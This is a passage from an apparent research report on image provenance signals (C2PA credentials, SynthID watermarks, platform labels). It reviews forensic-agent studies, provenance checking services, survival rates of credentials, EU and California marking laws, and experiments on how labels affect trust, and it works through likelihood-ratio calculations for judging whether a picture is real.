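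All six models date from 2024, and current ones probably handle dates much better. Newer models would not fix the test's larger flaw, which is that it gave the models no reason to doubt the record. They received it as plain text, with no information about who had signed it or whether the signature was valid. The experiment therefore tested whether models can compare a record with a story, but not whether they can tell when to distrust the record.

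In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (2025), a GPT model receives frames from a video and checks whether the place, event and people match the metadata. The model also looks for signs of synthetic content, which the paper calls "not ideal" because specialised detectors may find traces that a general model misses. All the test footage was real, so the tests could not show whether the model detects fakes.

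### Agents that choose between detectors

Forensic detectors often disagree, partly because each one is built to detect a particular kind of manipulation. A program trained on swapped faces may give a confident but meaningless score to a photograph with no faces in it. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) proposes handling this problem with a forensic agent, an AI model that decides which tools to run and how to interpret the results.

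The agent that Boato and colleagues propose would begin with the file's metadata, any C2PA record and related material online, and then pick forensic tests that suit the file. It would allow for tools whose errors are related and log every version it used. If the evidence was weak or contradictory, it would abstain and pass the case to a person. They suggest deciding when to abstain with methods such as conformal prediction, which limits the error rate among the cases that a system answers. Such a limit would help a newsroom decide which pictures an editor should check. The article is a proposal and contains no measurements.

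Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, built a simpler agent and measured what each part contributes. Their system runs seven detectors that together cover five kinds of manipulation. For each detector, an AI auditor looks at the picture, the detector's score and a short card describing its purpose, and discards the result if it doesn't apply. An AI judge then examines the picture and the remaining results, identifies any conflicts, reaches a verdict and names the detector it found decisive.

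The table gives results for 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from collections that none of the detectors had been trained or evaluated on. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| How the system reached a verdict | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images recognised | Likelihood ratio of a "manipulated" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule based on average scores | 100% | 7% | 1.1 |
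| One Gemma 4 agent, without separate auditors | 96% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Full system, using GPT-4o | 99% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Full system, using Gemma 4 | 95% | 47% | 1.8 |
| Full system, with GPT-5 as the judge | 86% | 82% | 4.8 |

The fixed rule failed because it judged a picture inauthentic if even one detector flagged it. If seven independent detectors each wrongly flagged 30% of authentic pictures, 92% of authentic pictures would be flagged by at least one. A model that runs every tool it can find and reports any alarm would make the same mistake.

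Changing the judge helped far more than any other part of the design. Li and colleagues conclude that a stronger model is better at deciding which detector to trust. That is plausible, but the judge also sees the picture, so GPT-5 may be better at recognising authentic photographs itself. Testing GPT-5 without the detectors would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

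The GPT-5 judge also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reason. It caught 86 manipulated images, but credited 14 of them to a detector that was not designed for that kind of manipulation. The judge always had to answer "authentic" or "manipulated", so the experiment did not test when an agent should abstain.

Other agents handle these decisions differently. *FACT* (2026) trains a small model to decide after each result whether another forensic tool is worth running. *AgentFoX* (2026) controls the order of the steps centrally, because an agent that chooses its own route may get stuck in a loop when the evidence conflicts. AIFo is the closest to what a model needs for the hospital photograph because, according to Li and colleagues, its agents reason over provenance information and metadata as well as detector outputs and visual cues.

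### An agent that treats missing reports as evidence

*MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) checks a whole news post instead of just the image file. One module looks for signs of AI generation, a second compares the picture with the headline, and a third searches the web for evidence about the claim. A final module applies fixed rules to the results and labels the post misinformation if the claim is false, if the picture does not match the headline, or if the first module's confidence that AI made the picture is above 60%. A post must pass all three checks to be accepted as authentic.

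This rule combines the question of whether an image was altered with the question of whether the event it shows happened, and the two need separate answers. MERIT could label the photograph of the American pilot in Kuwait misinformation because it was sharpened with AI, even after finding good evidence that the rescue happened.

Shopnil and colleagues tested MERIT on 1,000 posts, about 70% of them misinformation. It caught 79.1% of the misinformation and wrongly flagged 34.3% of the authentic news. The study's main score, F1, combines the share of misinformation a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The table compares F1 with the likelihood ratio of a flag for four systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. MMD-Agent is an earlier system that the researchers rebuilt.

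| System | F1 | Misinformation caught | Authentic news flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT's final module alone | 82.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 1.0 |
| Full MERIT | 81.7% | 79.1% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| MMD-Agent | 78.8% | 73.0% | 28.7% | 2.5 |
| MERIT without the web search | 78.7% | 71.4% | 23.7% | 3.0 |

The two measures rank the systems in opposite orders. The system with the highest F1 calls nearly everything misinformation, so its flags are almost worthless as evidence. It still scores well because most posts in the test are misinformation. Shopnil and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and also report accuracy averaged over the two classes. By that measure, the final module alone does barely better than guessing.

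The web search made MERIT's flags less reliable, even though looking for outside evidence is usually good advice. It helped the system catch false claims in the text, but it also raised false alarms, partly because MERIT treated a lack of search results as a bad sign. MERIT flagged a genuine article about a Northwestern University football victory because few pages mentioned the game. A strike reported last night would have the same problem. A model should estimate how much coverage a true claim would have received by now, just as it should consider whether a picture's supposed source normally signs its files.

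About three-fifths of the false alarms came from a weak match between the picture and the headline. For example, MERIT rejected a real article about a beached whale because the picture showed a whale but not where it was. News outlets often use general pictures like this. MERIT does not read C2PA records or watermarks, which might have shown where the picture was taken. It also always gives a verdict, even when "not enough evidence" would have been the right answer.

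### What checking tools return to a model

Companies now offer provenance checks that a model could call in the same way. OpenAI's service returns a separate entry for each signal in an image and deliberately gives no overall verdict. The C2PA entry has these fields:

- "outcome": whether the service found a record of AI generation from OpenAI.
- "validation_state": the condition of the manifest, which can be "trusted", "valid", "invalid" or "not_present".
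- "issuer": the organisation named as having issued the manifest.
- "model" and "generated_at": the generator and the time of generation, if known.

The SynthID entry has an outcome and, when available, a generator and a time. The time could be very useful. If a trusted record showed that OpenAI's generator had made the hospital image in July, it could not be a real photograph of last night's strike.

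The outcome is "detected" if a manifest names OpenAI and records AI generation, whether the manifest's state is "trusted" or "valid". The two states may deserve very different weight. If OpenAI uses the words as C2PA does, a "valid" manifest could come from a stranger who put OpenAI's name on a homemade certificate. A model should therefore check the state as well as the outcome, particularly if somebody would benefit from making a real photograph look synthetic.

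An "invalid" manifest is not reliable evidence of where the file came from, and "not_present" means the service found no manifest. Both produce the outcome "not_detected", which OpenAI warns does not prove that a person made the picture.

Provenance signals can disagree even in routine cases. In one example from OpenAI, an image has a trusted manifest from OpenAI but no detectable SynthID watermark. The manifest is far stronger evidence than the missing watermark, because watermarks can degrade and not every OpenAI image has one. A model that gave both signals equal weight would wrongly treat the evidence as balanced.

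The service doesn't accept video files, and a request can fail for reasons such as an unsupported format or too many queries. In those cases, the software should report to the model that no check took place. Reporting "not_detected" would misrepresent a technical fault as evidence about the file.

Google's Gemini app combines the result of its SynthID check with the model's own judgment of the picture in a single answer, so users may not be able to tell the two apart. The portrait tests suggest that the model's judgment is much less reliable than the SynthID check. It would help if the app always displayed the SynthID result separately.

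### An experiment to measure how far models update

None of these experiments shows whether a model changes its belief by about the right amount when a signal is present, missing, stripped or forged. *Text Over Image* comes closest, but it recorded only "real" or "fake" and did not establish how much weight the text deserved. An experiment that tested this would be fairly cheap to run.

Researchers could take 400 pictures with captions, half of them genuine, and ask a model for the probability that a camera took each one. They would then show it a report from a checking tool and ask again. Because the model sees only the report, the researchers could write the reports themselves and would not have to strip or forge anything. Each report would state how often real and fake pictures produce that result, which fixes the correct likelihood ratio. The score would be:

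share of the correct update = (log-odds after − log-odds before) / log of the likelihood ratio

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds means adding to the log-odds. A score of 1 means the model updated by the right amount, 0 means it didn't update on the report, and a score above 1 means it updated too much. For example, a valid credential with a likelihood ratio of 50 should raise a model's estimate from 50% to 98%. A model that moved only to 80% would score 0.35, and one that moved to 99.9% would score 1.77.

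The formula doesn't work when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because the denominator is then almost zero. Those cases need a direct comparison of the probabilities. The test could reuse the invented figures from earlier sections:

| What the model learns | Correct change in belief |
|---|---|
| A stranger's photograph has no credential, and hardly any photographs do | 50% to 49.97% |
| The picture is credited to an agency that signs 95% of its output, 90% of signatures survive, and this one has none | 80% to 37% |
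| The same, but the picture has mostly travelled as screenshots | 80% to 78% |
| Half of genuine files and 1% of fakes carry a valid credential, and this file has one | 50% to 98% |
| The same, but 10% of fakes carry one | 50% to 83% |

(In the two agency cases, the belief is that the agency supplied the picture, so the model would have to answer that question instead.)

The pairs of similar cases matter most. A model that became equally suspicious of every missing credential would fail the first three, even if its explanations sounded sensible. A model that treated "valid" as proof would give nearly the same answer in the last two. Since the model's first answer will rarely be exactly 50% or 80%, the researchers would calculate the correct second answer from the first answer it actually gave.

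With 400 pictures, the test could detect fairly small errors. If the change in log-odds varied between pictures with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average change would be 0.075. An average fall from 50% to 46% in the stranger's case would be about twice that, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The test would also vary the source of a statement. The words "edited with AI" could appear in a trusted manifest, in an unsigned Exif field or in a message from the user. A good model would change its judgment much more in response to the manifest than to the other two. This would settle whether models overrate all text about a picture or only fail to account for its source, a question *Text Over Image* left open. In half of the trials, the model could be required to judge the picture before seeing the text, to test whether that order helps.

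The researchers should also ask the model separately whether the caption is true. If a credential raised the model's confidence in the caption as much as its confidence that a camera captured the image, the model would be confusing an authentic file with a true claim.

Experiments should compare every model with a simple calculator that converts the model's first probability to odds and multiplies them by the stated likelihood ratio. If the calculator does better, it makes sense to have software do the arithmetic and have the model supply the starting estimate and explain the result.

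If every picture appears with every report, the reports no longer depend on whether the picture is real, so this design can measure how a report changes the model's probabilities but not whether its final answers are right. A second test could attach reports at the stated rates and compare the model's final probabilities with the truth. It would need several thousand pictures because only 1 fake in 100 would carry a forged credential.

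A final version of the experiment should leave out error rates, because ordinary users don't supply them with their pictures. The researchers would tell the model only that a photograph came through a particular messaging app or news site and had no credential. To score the model's answer, they would need to know how often that app or site preserves credentials.

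## Field studies: how often signals survive, and what happens when people rely on them

Researchers and journalists have started to count how often pictures still carry their credentials when people see them. Pictures on news sites and social media almost never do. New laws and cameras should raise the rate over the next few years, so what a model has learned about today's rates will soon be out of date.

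### How many news pictures carry a credential

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* gives the most direct count. It reports results from Metawatch, a crawler that fetches images from news sites and checks each one for a manifest. By 1 July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one. This is close to the invented rate of 0.2% used in the earlier calculation, where a missing credential hardly changed the model's estimate.

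Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and the other 11 came from seven sites in countries such as Kyrgyzstan, Mauritania and Japan. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker or news agency had signed any. A credential found on a news site may therefore be more likely to come from an AI company than from a photographer.

The sample is so small that a few sites could change the result. The count tripled from 5 to 15 between crawls on 3 June and 15 June, which is too fast to reflect a change in how newsrooms work. IPTC doesn't explain how it chose the sites. Even if the images were a random sample, the true share could be between about 0.12% and 0.36%.

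The crawl probably also undercounts the pictures that publishers sign, because the crawler collects only the copy a website sends its readers. Many sites deliver pictures through networks of servers that re-encode them to make pages load faster, which can break or remove a manifest. One of the 15 manifests had a valid signature but no longer matched its image, and IPTC gives re-encoding as the typical cause. If the servers had removed that manifest, Metawatch would have counted the picture as unsigned.

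The lower number is the right one for most models, because users usually give them copies found online. An editor who receives pictures directly from an agency needs to know how many of them the agency signs, and that number could be far higher.

### Where the signal disappears

Many AI image generators never add a signal that software can read. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made at least two images with each of 50 widely used generators. They searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and known watermarks, and read each company's documentation. Only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, and only five of those used C2PA. Nine put a visible label on the picture, but users could remove it in five of those cases.

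Marks were common where one company ran both the model and the app (8 of 10) and rare elsewhere (11 of 40). Many apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs lacked the watermark that comes with some of those models. Similarly, the version of OpenAI's video generator Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Knowing which model made a picture was therefore not enough to predict whether it would have a mark.

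Users can also remove a video's credentials accidentally. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which Sora's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. A model could therefore get different evidence about the same video from two honest users, depending on how each saved it.

Uploading is worse. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, but they had to open the description to see it, and it didn't mention AI. The test used only one clip. The earlier calculation about a news agency assumed that half of the agency's signatures would survive on platforms that often remove manifests.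 If none survive, a missing signature is no evidence about who supplied the picture.

Some platforms read the signals and label AI content, but not reliably. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, tested five platforms by posting more than 200 images and videos that Indicator had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October 2025, when Indicator found labels on 169 of 516 posts.

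IPTC (2026) explains the pattern in these failures. OpenAI and Google record the use of AI with a code in a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts the same code in ordinary, unsigned metadata. LinkedIn reads manifests but not the unsigned metadata, so it labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest reads both, but its software couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests. Each platform missed one company out of three, which is probably why both scored 67%.

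A model should therefore consider which generator a missing label would rule out. A picture posted to LinkedIn straight from ChatGPT should have a label, so a missing label is good evidence against that origin, but no evidence against Meta AI. Suppose a fake was equally likely to have come from any of the three companies, nobody had altered the file, and real pictures never get the label. A missing label would then lower a 50% suspicion to 25% on LinkedIn, but only to 46% on Instagram. The true drop will usually be smaller, because many people who want to deceive will strip the metadata first or choose a tool that adds none.

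Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Even a visible label may not reach a model, because it is part of the web page and can be lost when someone downloads the picture.

Finally, a mark may survive when the public has no tool that can read it. In August 2026 the publication Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, looked for public detectors at 13 companies that make AI content. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven companies appeared to have no dedicated detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Reuters found Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. EBU staff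 also saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

How a signal was lost affects what a model can usefully try next:

| What happened to the signal | What a model can still look for |
|---|---|
| The generator never added one | Statistical traces in the pixels, or an earlier copy with a known source |
| The manifest was lost when someone saved or uploaded the file | An invisible watermark, or the original file |
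| The platform read it but didn't show it | Nothing in the file, unless the platform left the data there |
| The tool couldn't recognise it | The same signal, with a tool that reads that format |

### Why an empty file will come to mean something else

Most of these measurements predate the laws that now require marking. The AI Act obliges companies providing generators in the European Union to mark their output so that software can detect it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) confirms that the duty applied to newer generators from 2 August. The dates for California come from the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*.

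| In force from | Where | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of newly released generators | Mark output in a form that software can detect |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers of generators with at least a million monthly users | Put disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a public detector |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of generators released before August | Meet the same marking duty |
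| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and avoid knowingly removing it |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Sites that offer AI models for download | Avoid knowingly offering generators that don't add the disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Offer a hidden disclosure about where the content came from |

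The rule for platforms could make the most difference to what a model receives, because it applies to the step where all eight platforms removed the Sora video's credentials. It covers social networks, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to National Law Review. But PolicyRisk notes that platforms must preserve data only if it follows a widely adopted standard and preserving it is technically feasible.

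The laws also cover open models only partly. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the European duty applies to finished products such as apps and websites, not to the developers of the models inside them. California's rule for download sites, which Mayer Brown (2025) describes, closes part of that gap. But it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and a site breaks the rule only if it knows the disclosures are missing.

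Some companies added provenance signals before the deadlines, a change a company can make for all its users at once. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company's images would carry SynthID watermarks as well as C2PA records. OpenAI extended the watermark to supported audio in July.

Cameras will take longer. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), an article on the Japanese site ITmedia, reports that the first camcorder to support C2PA, Sony's PXW-Z300, arrived only in 2025. Broadcasters now receive a growing number of signed photographs, but most specialised programs for editing news video can't handle C2PA records. The article says broadcasters still have to measure, among other things, how many credentials survive their own workflows. California's rule won't speed this up much at first, because it covers only devices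 first produced for sale from 2028, and people keep their phones for years.

Marks on AI output will probably spread faster than signatures on photographs. The spread of marks makes a file with neither more likely to be real, while the spread of signatures makes it more likely to be fake. Suppose a model gives a picture a 50% chance of being real, and 20% of fakes and 1% of real photographs carry a readable AI mark. Finding no mark should raise the estimate to 55%. If laws raised the share of marked fakes to 60%, finding no mark would raise it to 71%.

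Suppose camera credentials become more common, so that 30% of real photographs and 1% of fakes carry a valid one. A picture with neither a camera credential nor an AI mark would then have about a 64% chance of being real, if the two signals are independent. The missing credential lowers the estimate, but the missing AI mark still raises it by more. Nobody yet knows what the real percentages will be, and people could keep the share of marked fakes low by deliberately removing the marks. The model's software should supply current, dated rates, because the model may have learned its rates from a web where almost nothing had a mark.

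### What labels do to people

Most experiments on provenance labels use people because platforms design the labels for human viewers. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed mock-ups of news articles to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw three articles from a trusted outlet and three from a less trusted one (in Britain, the BBC and The Sun).

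People saw the photograph with either no label, a small Content Credentials logo below it, a short record giving details such as the source, date and place, or a full record that added a statement about verification and a longer edit history. They then rated the outlet and its images on seven-point scales. With no label, image credibility averaged about 4.1 and trust in the outlet about 3.9.

| Label below the photograph | Change in image credibility | Change in trust in the outlet |
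|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Short record | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full record | +0.77 | +0.50 |

People responded to the labels but had no way to check them. Where the researchers couldn't find a detail such as a date, they supplied one, and the edit histories were placeholder text. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it means that trust increased because people saw detail, whether or not it was true. A forger who wrote an equally thorough record might have gained as much trust.

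The less trusted outlets gained slightly more than the trusted ones. Trattner and colleagues present this as an opportunity for those outlets, and it may be one. But if readers have good reasons to distrust a newspaper's reporting, a record of where its photograph came from shouldn't remove those reasons.

The experiment used only stock or editorial photographs, none of them AI-generated, and participants rated whether the images in an outlet's coverage of the economy were fair, accurate and unbiased. The results therefore can't show whether labels help people tell real images from fake ones. Trattner and colleagues cite an earlier social media experiment by Feng and colleagues (2023), in which provenance labels helped people spot manipulated content but also reduced trust in credible sources. That loss of trust is hard to reconcile with the table, and it suggests that the effect of labels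 depends heavily on how and where people see them.

This experiment doesn't show how labelling some pictures affects trust in unlabelled ones, which is the effect that matters most for the policy of trusting signed media and doubting the rest. Many participants saw labels on one outlet's pictures and none on the other's. If they rated the unlabelled outlet lower than people who saw no labels at all did, it would mean that the labels had made them doubt the unlabelled pictures, but Trattner and colleagues don't report that comparison.

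These effect sizes don't apply to a model. A rise of half a point on a trust scale can't be converted into a likelihood ratio, and a model with the right tools can check a signature that a newspaper reader has to trust. Models may still have the same weakness, since a single line of unverified text reversed many models' verdicts in the medical experiment.

The results apply more directly to the people who read a model's answers. When a chatbot gives a user a picture's recorded date, place and edit history, its answer works much like the full label in the experiment. The user will probably trust the picture more, even if the signature failed or the signer is unfamiliar. A model should therefore include the signer's name and the result of the check alongside these details, and either omit details it couldn't verify or say they are unverified.

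### When a true record discredits a real picture

Labels can also make people doubt genuine photographs. In 2024 Meta began tagging images on Facebook and Instagram as AI-made. According to The Verge, photographers complained that the tag appeared on work they had only edited in Photoshop, which adds Content Credentials automatically. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info".

The photographers used an ordinary editing program that recorded its edits, and Meta used that record to apply a label that made a false claim about the origin of the whole picture. This is the first of Microsoft's reversal scenarios, except that there was no attacker. The new wording avoids the false claim, but viewers still can't tell from it whether AI removed a speck of dust or invented the scene.

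Two news pictures discussed earlier show that the remedy for a misjudged picture depends on why it was misjudged. The watermark on the photograph of the American pilot was genuine, so viewers needed the blurry original to see that the rescue was real. A valid camera credential might have stopped Grok from dismissing the photograph of the Glasgow fire, if Grok's software had read it.

The platform audits can't measure how common such mistakes are, because Indicator and the Washington Post uploaded only AI content. They could count missing labels but not false ones. An audit that also included real photographs, some with small AI edits, would measure the false positive rate, which a model needs before it can give a platform's "AI" label much weight.

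### The witness without a signing camera

The most serious objection to relying on credentials is that it could hurt people who have none, such as witnesses who have old phones or who turned signing off for their own safety. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that the absence of C2PA metadata can lower trust in a picture. C2PA's own study of possible harms, which the forum quotes, accepts that the tools "may result in human rights violations" and that states could misuse them. Signing is supposed to be optional, but the forum points out that companies could build products that override the user's choice.

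Arosha Bandara, a researcher at Britain's Open University, told The Washington Post that the extreme case would be a "potential dystopia" in which people have to mistrust every photograph until someone authenticates it.

Supporters reply that provenance can raise trust in signed media without lowering trust in unsigned media. Young and colleagues want organisations to use provenance this way for genuine photographs and documents. They also ask the industry to agree on labels and public education that would keep people from discrediting the many genuine files that will never have a secure provenance record.

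For a model that follows the rules of probability, the reply can't be literally true. If a credential raises its belief that a picture is real, a missing one must lower it, as in the earlier calculations. The size of the fall depends on *c*, the share of pictures that carry a credential:

fall without a credential = rise with a credential × c / (1 − c)

If a model's belief starts at 50% and a credential is perfect proof, finding one raises that belief to 100%. If 0.22% of pictures have a credential, as in the Metawatch crawl, not finding one lowers the belief from 50% to 49.89%, which is the largest fall any credential could cause at that rate. The reply is therefore almost exactly right at present, because so few pictures have credentials.

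The reply gets weaker as more pictures carry C2PA credentials. If 10% of pictures carried this perfect credential, the chance that a picture without it is authentic would fall to 44%. If 30% did, it would fall to 29%. Real credentials are imperfect, so the falls would be smaller, but better labels can't prevent them.

Unlike a calibrated model, people could come to trust signed pictures more while trusting unsigned ones as much as before, which would make them more trusting overall. That would be an improvement if they now dismiss too many real photographs, but a mistake if they already believe too many fakes.

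A model can avoid much of the unfairness by using the credential rates that fit the photographer's circumstances. Suppose that in the future 60% of real photographs and 5% of fakes worldwide carry a valid credential. A missing credential would then lower a 50% belief that a photograph is real to 30%. But in a besieged city where nearly everyone has an old phone, perhaps only 2% of real photographs and 1% of fakes would carry one, so a missing credential should lower the belief only to 49.7%. Applying the worldwide rates to the hospital photograph would be inaccurate as well as unfair, because the model's belief would be about 20 points too low just because the photographer had an old phone.

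A picture whose origin the model can't establish is harder to judge, since a fraudster can also claim to have an old phone or to be in danger. The general rate may then be the most accurate one available, but using it will make the model trust honest witnesses less. A developer could decide never to count a missing credential against a stranger's picture, and accept some loss of accuracy. At the rate Metawatch measured, that rule would change a 50% belief by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The loss will grow once most new phones sign their pictures, and developers will then have to decide whether protecting honest witnesses still justifies it.
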